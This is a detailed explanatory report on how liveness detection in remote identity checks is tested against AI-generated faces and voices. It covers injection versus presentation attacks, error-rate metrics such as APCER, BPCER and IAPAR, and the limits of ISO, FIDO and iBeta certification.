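# Measuring whether liveness detection keeps up with generative impersonation

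## How remote identity checks work and where generated faces enter

Banks, government offices and other online services use remote identity proofing to establish that an applicant they never meet is a particular real person. The applicant typically photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the two faces. Anyone can hold up a photograph of somebody else, so the service also needs to judge whether a real person is at the camera now. Liveness detection automates that judgement. For years it mostly had to catch printed photographs, screens and masks. Now it also has to catch AI-generated moving faces and speaking voices, which are cheap to produce and may resemble a chosen victim or belong to no real person.

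Liveness detection is the name for several different checks, and a generated face can reach them by more than one path. A good test result for one check on one path may be very weak evidence about the others, so it helps to follow a single application from start to finish.

### One account opening, from document to decision

Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone, with no employee on the other end. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for federal agencies and their suppliers, splits the process into three steps. In resolution, the service collects her driving licence and details such as her name and date of birth, enough to single out one person. In validation, it checks that the licence is authentic and that the details agree with a credible source. In verification, it uses a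 selfie to confirm that the person submitting the licence is the person to whom the state issued it. If all three steps succeed, the service sends a notice to a validated address and enrols her. Some services have an employee run the same steps over a video call. Either way, the service controls neither the phone nor the room she is in, unlike in a bank branch.

Selfie verification depends on three separate questions: whether the face matches the document, whether a live person is at the camera, and whether the data came from that camera.

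A thief who sends his own selfie with a stolen licence fails only on the face match. If he holds the victim's photograph up to the phone instead, the face matches and the camera is working as it should, but it is filming a photograph rather than a living person. If he replaces the camera's output with a recording of the victim's genuine selfie video, the face matches and the video shows a living person. Only a check on where the data came from, or on whether the service has seen that video before, would expose him.

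The NIST rules set maximum error rates for the face match and the live person, but not for the source of the data. For the face match, Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, which means that the software may wrongly match two different people's faces in at most 1 of every 10,000 comparisons. For the live person, they require that fewer than 7% of impersonation attacks in a laboratory test get past both the liveness check and the face match. The two figures are not comparable, because the first measures errors between ordinary strangers and the second measures deliberate attempts to fool the system. For the source of the data, the service must use technical controls that raise confidence in the sensor, analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, and test its analysis software against whatever forgeries are available. It must also document how many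 forgeries the software missed and disclose the figure to organisations that rely on the service, if they ask. A service could meet this last requirement even if its forgery detector were poor.

Temoshok and colleagues state that comparing a captured face with a document does not prevent injected forgeries. An impersonator's forgery is made to resemble the victim, so it can pass the comparison.

### Passive checks, active checks and special hardware

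*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), the ISO/IEC framework standard, defines liveness detection fairly narrowly, as measuring a person's anatomy or reactions to determine whether a living subject is present at the point of capture. Signs of life include the way skin and blood absorb light, a pulse, and a deliberate response to an instruction. People who buy these products tend to use "liveness" more broadly, for everything that might stop a fake face from being approved.

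Passive checks require nothing of the user. Software examines the image or video it receives for signs of paper, screens, masks or digital manipulation. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, NIST's test of such software, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) point out that it is practical because it can run on a server, after the fact, on pictures from any ordinary camera. Relying only on the picture also makes these checks vulnerable to image generators, which can produce the whole picture.

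Active checks add a challenge, such as an instruction to blink or turn the head, and an attacker has to produce the expected response. This works well in principle against a photograph or an old recording, provided the attacker cannot predict the challenge. It proves less when a real person performs the movement behind somebody else's generated face, because the head turns on request. The challenge then tests whether the face-altering software can follow the movement without visible errors. Temoshok and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they require employees on video calls to introduce random cues, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of the face.

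Some checks use special hardware, such as depth sensors, near-infrared light, or lights that flash in a known pattern while the camera records. These supply evidence that an ordinary colour picture lacks. For example, a depth sensor can detect that a screen showing a face is flat. But a service that accepts applications through a web browser on any laptop usually cannot assume that applicants have this equipment. A depth reading also helps only if nobody tampers with it between the sensor and the service.

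Automated detection of fakes shown to a sensor is formally called presentation attack detection (PAD). In a note to its definition, ISO/IEC says that PAD cannot infer the subject's intent. Yet the standard defines a presentation attack as one made with the goal of interfering with the system, and a bona fide presentation as one made without that goal. An honest applicant in bad light, holding the phone at an odd angle, can look much like an attacker to the software. Testers therefore measure the rate of such wrongful rejections (BPCER) as carefully as the rate of missed attacks (APCER).

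### In front of the lens or behind it

Standards writers commonly draw a biometric system as a chain in which a sensor captures data, a processor extracts features, a comparator checks them against a stored reference, and the system makes a decision. Arrows mark the places where somebody could interfere. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a set of conference slides by the director of a French testing laboratory, shows nine arrows. Arrow 1, at the sensor, marks the presentation attack, in which the attacker shows something to a camera that is working properly. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data at or just behind the capture stage, before the system analyses it, so nothing has to appear in front of the camera. The remaining seven arrows mark interference further along, such as overriding the comparator or altering the stored reference, and belong to general computer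 security.

The ISO/IEC 30107 series, the main family of standards for liveness testing, covers only arrow 1. It expressly excludes replacement of the sensor and protection of the link between the sensor and the rest of the system. CEN/TS 18099, a separate and much newer European specification edited by Carta, covers injection.

A generated video can arrive by either route. The same file could play on a tablet in front of the phone's camera, which is a presentation attack, or replace the camera's output, which is an injection attack. A camera filming a screen also records glare, the pixel pattern and perhaps the screen's edges, and the face loses quality. An injected video loses little or no quality and has no such signs of a screen, so the detector can only examine the face itself. Carta concludes that attackers have moved to injection because the best current systems catch screens easily.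 He runs a laboratory that sells injection testing, so he has some stake in the claim, and NIST's 2023 evaluation supports the part about screens only for some products and conditions. His point that injection preserves image quality does not depend on either claim.

Defences against injection examine either the content, for signs of forgery, or its source. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the identity company Verigram, describes a system that tries to distinguish a physical camera from software imitating one, without examining the picture. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues treat it as a complement to liveness detection. A source check alone would accept a tablet held up to a genuine camera, while a liveness check alone may accept an injected video that is convincing enough. Source checks are also difficult on personal devices, where, as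 Ngan and colleagues observe, a virtual camera is not easy to distinguish from a physical one.

A certificate showing a result under ISO/IEC 30107 may cover generated faces that the laboratory showed on a screen, but it does not cover the same faces injected. The product might still catch injected faces because, as Temoshok and colleagues note, they also have to get past any presentation attack detection that is running. They add that such detection is not enough in every case. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists injection as a separate threat and gives the example of a deepfake video of the person on a stolen driving licence. The countermeasures it lists for injection combine active and passive checks with sensor authentication and channel protection.

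### What the generators produce

Attackers have one of two aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to recognise him as a particular other person. In evasion, he wants it not to recognise him as himself, for instance because he is on a watchlist or already has an account under another name. The standards' terms for these attackers are "impostor" and "concealer", and both kinds try to open accounts.

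An impersonator can use a face swap to put the victim's face on a real performer in a video. The head movements and usually the room are real, so the performer may respond convincingly to an instruction to turn left. Reenactment instead animates a picture of the victim with someone else's expressions and movements. In both cases the face should match the victim's document, so the liveness and source checks have to detect the attack.

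A fully synthetic face is a picture of a person who does not exist. Carta associates it with concealment, since an attacker can use it to hide his identity. It does not help him use a genuine stolen licence, which carries somebody else's photograph. But if he also forges a document with the synthetic face on it, the face match succeeds because both pictures show the same invented person. The main obstacles are then the validation step, which includes a comparison against outside records, and anything the liveness check can detect in the selfie.

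Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice, using words that person never spoke. It matters for services that recognise customers by voice or confirm identity in a call. As with faces, an attacker may present a cloned voice by playing it to a microphone, or inject it directly into the audio data.

People say "deepfake" for all of these, and for forged documents too. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo had published a taxonomy to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. Testers use a finer unit called the attack species, which is a class of attack items made by one production method, such as all videos from one face-swap program. Videos from two face-swap programs belong to two species, even if they look the same to a person, because the programs may leave different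 traces and a detector may catch one program's videos and miss the other's.

### Fraud on record

Much of the published evidence on how often these attacks happen comes from companies that sell detection, and they usually report a growth percentage without the base figure. There is less official evidence, but it is easier to interpret. In a November 2024 alert, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) described a rise since 2023 in financial institutions' reports of suspected deepfakes. FinCEN (2024) also found that criminals had opened accounts using identities suspected of being produced with generative AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. This shows that identity checks have failed in live use at regulated institutions, but it is weaker evidence about liveness detection in particular, because much of the alert concerns forged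 identity documents, which is a failure of validation. A rise in reports can also come partly from more people looking for deepfakes. Institutions often found the fakes only when they reviewed the account-opening documents a second time, so an unknown number presumably remain undetected.

In a Spanish case from August 2026, police arrested a man in Murcia after the AI mask over his face failed, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026). He is accused of trying 38 times to impersonate 30 people in live video checks at a company that issues digital certificates, which carry legal weight as signatures across the EU. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he was exposed when a brief glitch showed the camera his real face. If that account is right, the decisive evidence came from a fault in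 the attacker's software that other programs may not have. The case also can't show how often such attacks succeed, because the police figures don't include people whose software did not glitch.

### Two meanings of "keeping up"

When a vendor or regulator claims that liveness detection is keeping up with generative AI, this can mean two things. The first is that detectors catch the attacks now in circulation. When new generators appear, someone collects samples of their output, developers retrain the detectors on them, and the next test shows whether error rates have come back down. This cycle can occur even if the makers of the generators aren't thinking about liveness detection.

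The other meaning is that detectors catch adaptive attacks, which the attacker chooses or changes in response to what he knows or observes about the defence. Somebody who makes 38 attempts on one company has many chances to observe its defence. Adapting doesn't always require technical skill. FinCEN warns in its alert that applicants with forged documents may claim repeated technical glitches, or ask to switch to another means of communication, when a live check comes up.

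ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the standard for testing and reporting, warns that error rates measured on one set of attack instruments cannot be assumed to hold for a different set. This warning applies to both meanings. A tester can respond to this year's attacks by updating the set, but that is not enough against an adaptive attacker, who will look for whatever the set left out and can start looking after the test is over.

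## Computing and reading the error rates

A liveness test with well-chosen, current attacks can still mislead, because the same results can produce several different percentages. The figure on a vendor's web page depends on which failures the tester counted and what they averaged. The arithmetic is rarely harder than fractions, so anyone with the raw counts can redo it.

### What each rate counts

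The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the main error rates. Some describe the liveness software alone, and others describe the whole system, including the face match.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| APCER, attack presentation classification error rate | attacks of one species that the liveness software passes as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species |
| BPCER, bona fide presentation classification error rate | genuine presentations that the software flags as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations |
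| APNRR, attack presentation non-response rate | attacks of one species that get no response ÷ all attacks of that species |
| BPNRR, bona fide presentation non-response rate | genuine presentations that get no response ÷ all genuine presentations |
| IAPAR, impostor attack presentation accept rate | impersonation attacks of one species that the whole system accepts ÷ all impersonation attacks of that species |
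| FRR, false reject rate | genuine transactions that the whole system rejects ÷ all genuine transactions |
| RIAPAR, relative impostor attack presentation accept rate | IAPAR + FRR, both at the same threshold |

nlfnorm.cz's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of the standard, gives the formal notation. Resᵢ is 1 if the software classifies presentation i as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as genuine. For N attacks of one species, APCER = 1 − (Σ Resᵢ) ÷ N. For N genuine presentations, BPCER = (Σ Resᵢ) ÷ N.

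Sometimes the software returns no verdict because it declines to process the image or crashes. ISO/IEC leaves the evaluator to define a non-response (for example, no image within five seconds) and to specify when it counts as an error. In NIST's 2023 test, Ngan and colleagues counted every such failure as a detected attack.

How a tester counts non-responses can change the error rates considerably. Suppose 1,000 genuine users try a product, which flags 20 of them as attackers and fails to respond to another 50. BPCER is 2.1% if the tester leaves out the non-responses and 7% if they count as false alarms. For attacks, counting non-responses as detections lowers the error rate. A vendor who leaves them out for genuine users but counts them as detections for attackers therefore gets a lower error rate for both.

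### The average and the worst species

Suppose a laboratory tries six attack species 100 times each, and the software misses 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 27 attacks. The average miss rate is 5% (30 of 600), but the worst species has an APCER of 27%. An attacker who uses that species gets past the software about once in four tries, even though the software caught 497 of the 500 other attacks.

ISO/IEC therefore recommends reporting the APCER of the most successful species within a given attack potential, a score for how much time, skill and equipment an attack needs. The explanation on nlfnorm.cz is that a competent attacker will use the most effective method he can manage. The worst measured rate is also a safer guide to untested attacks. Attackers who pick a method at random, or because it is easy, would succeed less often.

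The average can still be useful when the operator can limit which species attackers use. ISO/IEC compares two systems on ten species. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because anyone who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. If the operator could prevent attackers from using that species, the first system would be the better choice. But an operator can't control which face-swap programs strangers use, so this exception will seldom apply to generated faces.

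Certifiers can limit both figures. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity products, does so in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A remote face verification product may accept at most 7% of the impersonation attacks in any one species and must accept fewer than 4% of all attacks. A product that accepted 6% of the attacks in every species would meet the per-species limit but fail the overall one.

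Worst-species reporting works only if the species are narrow. If the laboratory in the six-species example had grouped the weak species with the three that had no misses, the worst rate would have been 27 in 400, or 6.75%, and the same software would have met a 7% limit.

### Thresholds and the trade-off

Liveness software commonly produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Ngan and colleagues had each algorithm return a score between −1, for certainty that a picture showed no attack, and +1, for certainty that it did. At a threshold T, the two error rates are:

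BPCER(T) = genuine pictures with a score of T or more ÷ all genuine pictures

APCER(T) = attack pictures with a score below T ÷ all attack pictures

Raising T makes the software reject fewer genuine users but accept more attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Anyone can get an APCER of 0% by setting T so low that the software rejects everybody.

A detection error trade-off (DET) curve shows both error rates at every threshold. ISO/IEC puts APCER on the horizontal axis and BPCER on the vertical, whereas Ngan and colleagues do the opposite, so the labels are worth checking. Either way, a curve nearer the bottom left corner is better. Testers often use logarithmic axes, which make good systems easier to tell apart, according to the guide *Biometric Testing Best Practices*.

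To get a single number from the curve, a tester fixes one error rate and reports the other. APCER at BPCER = 1% is the share of attacks that get through when the software flags 1% of genuine users. Ngan and colleagues recommend this measure for places such as automatic border gates, where nearly everyone is honest and queues are disruptive. For access to bank accounts, where a missed attack does more harm, they prefer BPCER at APCER = 1%. In ISO/IEC shorthand, BPCER20 is the BPCER when APCER is 5%, or 1 in 20.

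Products can rank differently by BPCER at a fixed APCER than by APCER at a fixed BPCER, because their DET curves can cross. For one impersonation attack type in the NIST test, the algorithm that came first at a fixed APCER was not among the top ten at a fixed BPCER. A buyer should decide which error rate to hold constant before looking at the rankings.

A tester knows which pictures are attacks, so after the test they can find the threshold that gives an error rate of exactly 1%. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand and accept whatever error rates follow. It can estimate its BPCER from live traffic, since almost all its sessions are genuine, but it has no comparable way to estimate its APCER, which is a practical reason to fix BPCER. FIDO Alliance rules are closer to the bank's situation, because the vendor sets the threshold and the laboratory keeps it fixed throughout the test.

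### Equal error rate and ACER

Research papers often report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. An EER of 2% means that, at that threshold, the software misses 2% of attacks and flags 2% of genuine users. The EER is useful for comparing algorithms on the same data, but it doesn't show how the software performs at other thresholds, including the one a service will use.

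In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) trained the image classifier ResNet18 to detect presentation attacks. Its EER on the test data was 1.89%. At the decision threshold they used, it caught all 1,793 attacks but also flagged 3,131 of 30,000 genuine pictures, a BPCER of 10.44%.

The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of the two errors, (APCER + BPCER) ÷ 2. For ResNet18 it was 5.22%, half of 10.44%. A model that passed every genuine user and missed 10.44% of attacks would have the same ACER, but a bank would regard it very differently.

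ACER is also calculated in two ways. *Cross-ethnicity Face Anti-spoofing Recognition Challenge* (2020), a review of a research competition, uses an APCER pooled over all attacks. *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) uses the highest APCER of any attack category. If the software in the six-species example had a BPCER of 3%, its ACER would be 4% by the first method and 15% by the second.

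According to the rules on nlfnorm.cz, a report that combines APCER and BPCER into one figure does not conform to the standard. Researchers still publish one such figure, ACER. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on detecting fake irises, describes the metric as deprecated but includes it for comparison with earlier work. That is a fair reason in a research paper, but it doesn't help a buyer. *FD-MAD* (2026), a paper on pictures that blend two people's faces, uses a more useful format, giving the EER along with BPCER at APCERs of 1% and 20%.

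### From the liveness check to the whole system

A fake that passes the liveness check still has to match the victim's face. IAPAR measures how often an attack does both, so it can't be higher than APCER on the same attacks at the same settings. US federal rules require an IAPAR below 7%. IAPAR can be much lower than APCER for reasons unrelated to liveness. If a laboratory's fakes are poor likenesses, the face match rejects them and the liveness check appears to have done well. A buyer who wants to judge the liveness check needs its APCER too.

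IAPAR doesn't suit attacks by someone trying to avoid recognition, since he wants the match to fail. ISO/IEC has a separate measure for these attacks, the concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR), which is the share of them that end in a rejection.

The 2023 edition of the standard added RIAPAR, the sum of the rate at which a system accepts impersonation attacks (IAPAR) and the rate at which it rejects genuine users (FRR). ID R&D, a company that sells liveness software, works through an example with 10,000 genuine samples and 1,000 impersonation attacks. The liveness check rejects 420 genuine samples and the face match rejects another 5, so FRR is 4.25%. Four attacks pass the liveness check, and three of those also match their victims, so IAPAR is 0.3%. RIAPAR is therefore 4.55%.

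Nearly all of that figure comes from false alarms in the liveness check. ID R&D argues that reporting RIAPAR will expose products that achieve "perfect" security by rejecting genuine users. The argument is sound, though the company has an interest in the metric because it promotes its own product as unusually easy for genuine users.

RIAPAR has the same weakness as ACER because it treats the two errors as interchangeable. An example on nlfnorm.cz shows this, though it probably wasn't meant to. With a very strict threshold, the system accepts no attacks and rejects 65% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 65%. With a more lenient threshold, it accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 42%. The second setting scores better, but no bank could use a system that accepts 41% of attacks. ISO/IEC oddly forbids combining the errors of the liveness check but requires combining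 those of the whole system. RIAPAR is useful only when reported with IAPAR and FRR.

### How much zero misses can prove

Suppose the software misses none of 150 attacks. If its true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2%. So, at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%.

The "Rule of 3" is a shortcut for estimating the upper limit on the error rate, which is about 3 ÷ N when N independent attempts produce no errors. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss. The rule also applies to each species separately, so if the 150 attempts cover six species with 25 attempts each, the limit for any one species is about 12%.

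In practice the attempts are rarely independent. A laboratory might make ten attempts with fakes of each of 15 people. If the software catches the first fake of somebody's face, it will probably catch the next nine, so they add little information. If all ten attempts for each person always had the same outcome, the laboratory would have only 15 independent results, and the upper limit would rise from 2% to about 18%. The real limit lies between these two figures, depending on how similar the repeated attempts are. Reusing a few masks or videos has the same effect as reusing a few people.

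*Biometric Testing Best Practices* advises testers to recruit as many people as they can before adding attempts per person. FIDO requires 15 people for its attack tests.

When the software does make errors, the true error rate may be higher or lower than the measured one. With 27 misses in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 37%. For genuine users, the guide offers a "Rule of 30": a tester who has seen at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. If the expected BPCER is 1%, seeing 30 errors takes about 3,000 independent genuine attempts. ISO/IEC wants testers to exceed this number.

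FIDO Alliance rules take account of this uncertainty for some error rates but not for IAPAR. For FRR and the false accept rate (how often the system accepts a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the victim), the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit. For IAPAR, only the measured rate has to comply. FIDO reasons that vendors will aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance. Vendors may well do so, but a buyer can't tell from a pass whether they did.

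Confidence intervals account for random sampling error, but not for attack species the laboratory never tried or for a more skilful tester. ISO/IEC warns that another tester may get a higher or lower APCER for the same species, and that training could raise it.

### What a fraud team sees

APCER is measured on attacks and BPCER on genuine users, but a fraud team sees both groups in one queue of flagged sessions. The share of attacks in that queue depends on how common attacks are.

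If 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, software with an APCER of 3% and a BPCER of 5% catches 97 attacks and misses 3. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 genuine sessions, or 4,995. The queue of flagged sessions therefore holds 5,092, of which about 1.9% are attacks.

If π is the share of all sessions that are attacks, the general formula is:

share of flags that are attacks = π(1 − APCER) ÷ [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π)BPCER]

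When attacks are rare, the share of flagged sessions that are attacks depends mostly on BPCER. If the software in this example caught every attack, that share would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting BPCER from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 8.9%. A low share matters for security as well as convenience, because reviewers who see about 50 honest people for every attacker may start to approve flagged sessions out of habit.

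The same calculation shows why accuracy and precision figures from a test set don't carry over to live use. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and genuine users, 95% of this software's flags would be correct. In the live example, software that approved everyone would be 99.9% accurate.

A service rarely knows π, since it can count only the attacks it has noticed. It can still calculate the formula for several plausible values. If 1% of sessions were attacks, for instance, about 16% of the flags would be correct.

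### Why BPCER needs a breakdown by group

False alarms may affect some groups of honest users more than others. Suppose 90% of a service's applicants belong to groups with a BPCER of 0.4%, and the other 10% belong to a group with a BPCER of 10.4%. The overall BPCER is only 1.4%, but the smaller group accounts for about three quarters of the honest people the software flags.

Error rates can differ widely between demographic groups. A ResNet18 model trained by Ntung and colleagues flagged 0.38% of genuine pictures of African subjects, 0.18% of those of East Asian subjects and 10.44% of those of Central Asian subjects. The training data included no Central Asian subjects, but another model trained on the same data flagged 2.89% of their pictures, so much of the error came from the model. The study used a single dataset and doesn't show that any group's faces are inherently harder to check.

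Error rates are likely to differ by skin tone, age and sex. Ntung and colleagues note that darker skin reflects less light, so a camera captures less detail in poor conditions. Make-up and facial hair change the surface that a passive check examines, and older people may take longer to follow the instructions in an active check. A service that doesn't measure error rates separately for these groups could exclude some customers without noticing.

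The tester should compare groups at one threshold, because a service normally applies the same threshold to everyone. Ngan and colleagues chose the setting that brought BPCER closest to 3% for white men and measured the other groups at that setting.

FIDO offers an optional test of this kind. FRR has to be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups, with 245 subjects in total and at least 50 in each group. Groups this small can reveal only large differences. Even if the system rejected none of 50 people who tried once each, the true rate could still be about 6%. The test covers the whole system, so it doesn't separate the liveness check from the face match. It also looks at age, gender and skin tone separately, so it could miss a problem that mainly affects older women with dark skin.

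Laboratories sell similar tests. iBeta, for example, recruits additional subjects to enlarge each group and classifies their skin tone on the ten-shade Monk scale, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias*. Its test follows ISO/IEC 19795-10, a separate standard for measuring how biometric performance varies between groups.

### Checking a claim of "0% APCER"

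ID R&D reports "perfect scores" for its product in an iBeta test that included 3D masks, with no attacks accepted and no genuine users rejected. It is helpful that the company gives both figures, but it doesn't state how many attempts or people were behind either zero. A buyer who meets a claim like this should ask for:

- **The attack species.** The list should show whether the tester presented the attacks to a camera or injected them, since ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device. Each species should have its own result, and two face-swap programs should count as two species.
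- **The number of attempts, people and attack items per species.** Three divided by the number of attempts gives the most favourable upper limit on the miss rate. Three divided by the number of people or items, whichever is smaller, gives a rough idea of how much worse it could be.
- **BPCER at the same threshold.** The vendor should state how many genuine users took part and give results by age, sex and skin tone. Without a BPCER, 0% APCER says almost nothing.
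- **The treatment of non-responses.** The tester should give the non-response rates for attacks and genuine users, and explain how they affected the error rates.
- **The part of the system under test.** If the figure is really an IAPAR, the face match may have stopped some of the attacks.
- **The meaning of one attempt.** A single transaction may allow several tries, and an attacker who can keep starting new ones has a better chance than the rate for one suggests.
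- **The product version, devices, settings and test date.** ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so the buyer should confirm that the vendor is selling what the laboratory tested.

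## Laboratory tests for photos, screens and masks

A vendor who advertises a result under ISO/IEC 30107-3 has usually paid a laboratory to attack its product with printed photographs, screens and masks. The standard sets out how to run such a test and what to report, but it leaves the choice of fakes largely to the evaluator and sets no limit on how many may fool the product. A buyer therefore can't tell from the standard alone how hard the test was.

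### Choosing the target and the attacks

The evaluator first defines the item under test, which may be the liveness check alone, the capture device, or the full system with its face match. For the liveness check alone, the evaluator sees each verdict and reports APCER. A capture device either obtains a usable picture or doesn't, and the evaluator often can't tell whether a failure came from a liveness check or an ordinary image-quality check. The evaluator therefore reports the attack presentation acquisition rate (APAR), the share of attacks of one species that yield a usable picture. For the full system, the evaluator reports IAPAR. Under the rules on nlfnorm.cz, the report must also give all settings and state how much the evaluator knew about the defence.

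Next the evaluator decides whether to imitate an impostor or a concealer, and how broad the test should be. The test can cover a device whose future use is unknown, attacks suited to one application, or only a supplier's specific claim. A supplier whose only claim is to stop printed photographs can therefore get a proper ISO report limited to that claim.

The laboratory must also choose which species of fake to test. To impersonate someone, a fake has to pass the liveness and quality checks and match the victim. Ideally the laboratory would test a representative sample of all the fakes that might do this, but ISO (2023) acknowledges that there may be no such sample. Its example is fingerprints, where current materials alone could give tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical analysis would require hundreds of thousands of presentations.

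For fingerprint readers, an annex gives a minimum set of three species, made from silicone, gelatine and laser prints, but it gives no equivalent set for faces. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4*, a profile for testing mobile devices, raised its recommended minimum from three to six. Six is still very few if each face-swap program counts as a species.

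### Running the test and writing it up

One person may supply the face, another make the mask and a third wear it. The evaluator has to report how many people filled each role and how experienced they were, because skill affects the result. In a full-system test of impersonation, the wearer must not be enrolled as a genuine user, because the software might then match the wearer's own face underneath the mask.

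A vendor may define correct use so strictly that the test includes only genuine users who behave ideally. The standard's example is a fingerprint test that excludes everyone without perfectly clean fingers. The equivalent for faces would be to test only people who hold the phone steady in good light. False alarms tend to fall on people who use the product slightly wrongly, so leaving them out makes BPCER look better than it will be in service.

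The standard suggests testing attacks in two phases. The evaluator tries every fake briefly, then tests the ones that got through at greater length. If a fake falls short in the second phase, the evaluator should try to improve how it is made or presented. This step comes closest to imitating an attacker who learns from failure, but it is only a recommendation, and the evaluator stops improving the fakes when the laboratory's time runs out.

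The full report gives the number of fakes, species and people, and breaks the results down by species and by the person whose face the laboratory copied. For good security reasons, vendors and laboratories may publish a shorter version that redacts or generalises sensitive details, including how the laboratory made the fakes. This public version can therefore omit information a buyer needs to judge the test.

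### A procedure without a pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3 prescribes no algorithm or sensor, covers only attacks at the capture device and sets no maximum error rate. Only an evaluation can conform to the standard, and it does so if the laboratory plans, runs and reports it as required. A laboratory could find that a product misses every attack and still issue a conformant report. On a product page, "ISO 30107-3 compliant" means at most that somebody tested the product by this method.

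Certification schemes set the pass marks. One of them, Common Criteria, is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020) adapts it to presentation attacks and includes pass criteria and maximum error rates. The product must first detect a standard set of fakes well enough. The evaluator then tries to defeat it, using no more skill, time and equipment than the chosen attack potential allows. According to nlfnorm.cz, the product fails if a single "golden fake" works repeatedly, however well it did in the first stage.

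Schemes that set a percentage are more forgiving. They are also what face verification vendors tend to advertise, usually with a level attached.

### What "Level 2" means

The phrase "ISO 30107-3 Level 2" combines the name of the standard with a difficulty level that comes from the schemes. The standard's own levels of evaluation are the three possible items under test, and none is harder to pass than another.

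iBeta has three. In a July 2026 letter about a fingerprint product from the company Identy, iBeta (2026) describes a Level 1 test as one that uses only simple, readily available methods and allows eight hours for each type of fake. The letter attributes this limit on technique to the testing contract. The people whose fingerprints iBeta copied were cooperative and willing to provide any sample it needed, which makes the test stricter in one respect, since a thief usually has to work with whatever he can find.

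Levels 1 and 2 limit how much money and time testers can spend. Level 3 eases both limits but keeps a deadline, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. For Level 3, iBeta sourced custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and had artists make pieces that imitate the movements an active check requires. Its testers also vary the lighting and consider what an attacker might know about the system. A Level 1 letter doesn't show whether a system can detect such attacks.

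iBeta's procedure in the Identy test alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks. A laboratory that ran 900 attacks in this pattern would collect 300 genuine presentations. Under the Rule of 30 that is enough for a reliable BPCER only if the rate is around 10% or higher, so a low false alarm rate from such a test is a rough figure.

*Challenges in Biometrics* (Schuckers, 2026), a talk by a co-author of FIDO's requirements, describes separate FIDO Alliance programmes for identity documents, for the biometric components that unlock passkeys, and for matching a selfie to a document. The last two include attack tests, and *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) specifies the same attacks for both. For each of 14 species, or types of fake, the laboratory makes fakes of 15 people. It tries each of the 210 fakes ten times, which gives 150 attacks per species and 2,100 altogether.

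| FIDO certificate | Attacks it may accept per species | Attacks it may accept overall | People in the matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component, BioLevel 1 | 22 of 150 | no separate limit | 25 |
| Component, BioLevel 1+ | 22 of 150 | no separate limit | 245 |
| Component, BioLevel 2 | 10 of 150 | no separate limit | 25 |
| Component, BioLevel 2+ | 10 of 150 | no separate limit | 245 |
| Face verification, Level 1 | 10 of 150 | 84 of 2,100 | 25 |
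| Face verification, Level 2 | 10 of 150 | 84 of 2,100 | 100 |

A higher level at iBeta therefore means harder attacks. For a FIDO component, BioLevel 2 uses the same attacks as BioLevel 1 but sets a stricter limit. For FIDO face verification, Level 2 tests the face match more thoroughly but has the same liveness requirements as Level 1. Level 2 therefore gives buyers a reason to expect better resistance to fakes in the first two cases, but not in the third.

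The two organisations also measure different things. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) treats IAPAR as a measure for full-system testing, separate from PAD testing. FIDO's limits are all on IAPAR, so a product's face matching can help it pass. Since ISO sets no pass mark, a buyer with an iBeta letter should ask both what iBeta measured and what error rate it allowed.

### How much the FIDO limits allow

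Ten accepted attacks out of 150 sounds like a small, evenly spread risk. But each fake gets ten tries, so a product could pass even if one person's fake worked every time and the other 14 never did. This would be a golden fake, and it would sink the product under Common Criteria. The overall limit of 84 leaves room for one such fake in eight of the 14 species. (FIDO's rule for the overall rate reads "less than 4%", which would make the maximum 83, but its worked example allows 84.)

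A face verification service must also stop a user after five transactions, although FIDO recommends switching this limit off during the test. If each attempt had an independent 10 in 150 chance of success, an attacker would get through within five attempts about 29% of the time. If all the successes came from one fake that worked every time, repeated attempts would not help, and the attacker's chances would depend on whose face the fake copied.

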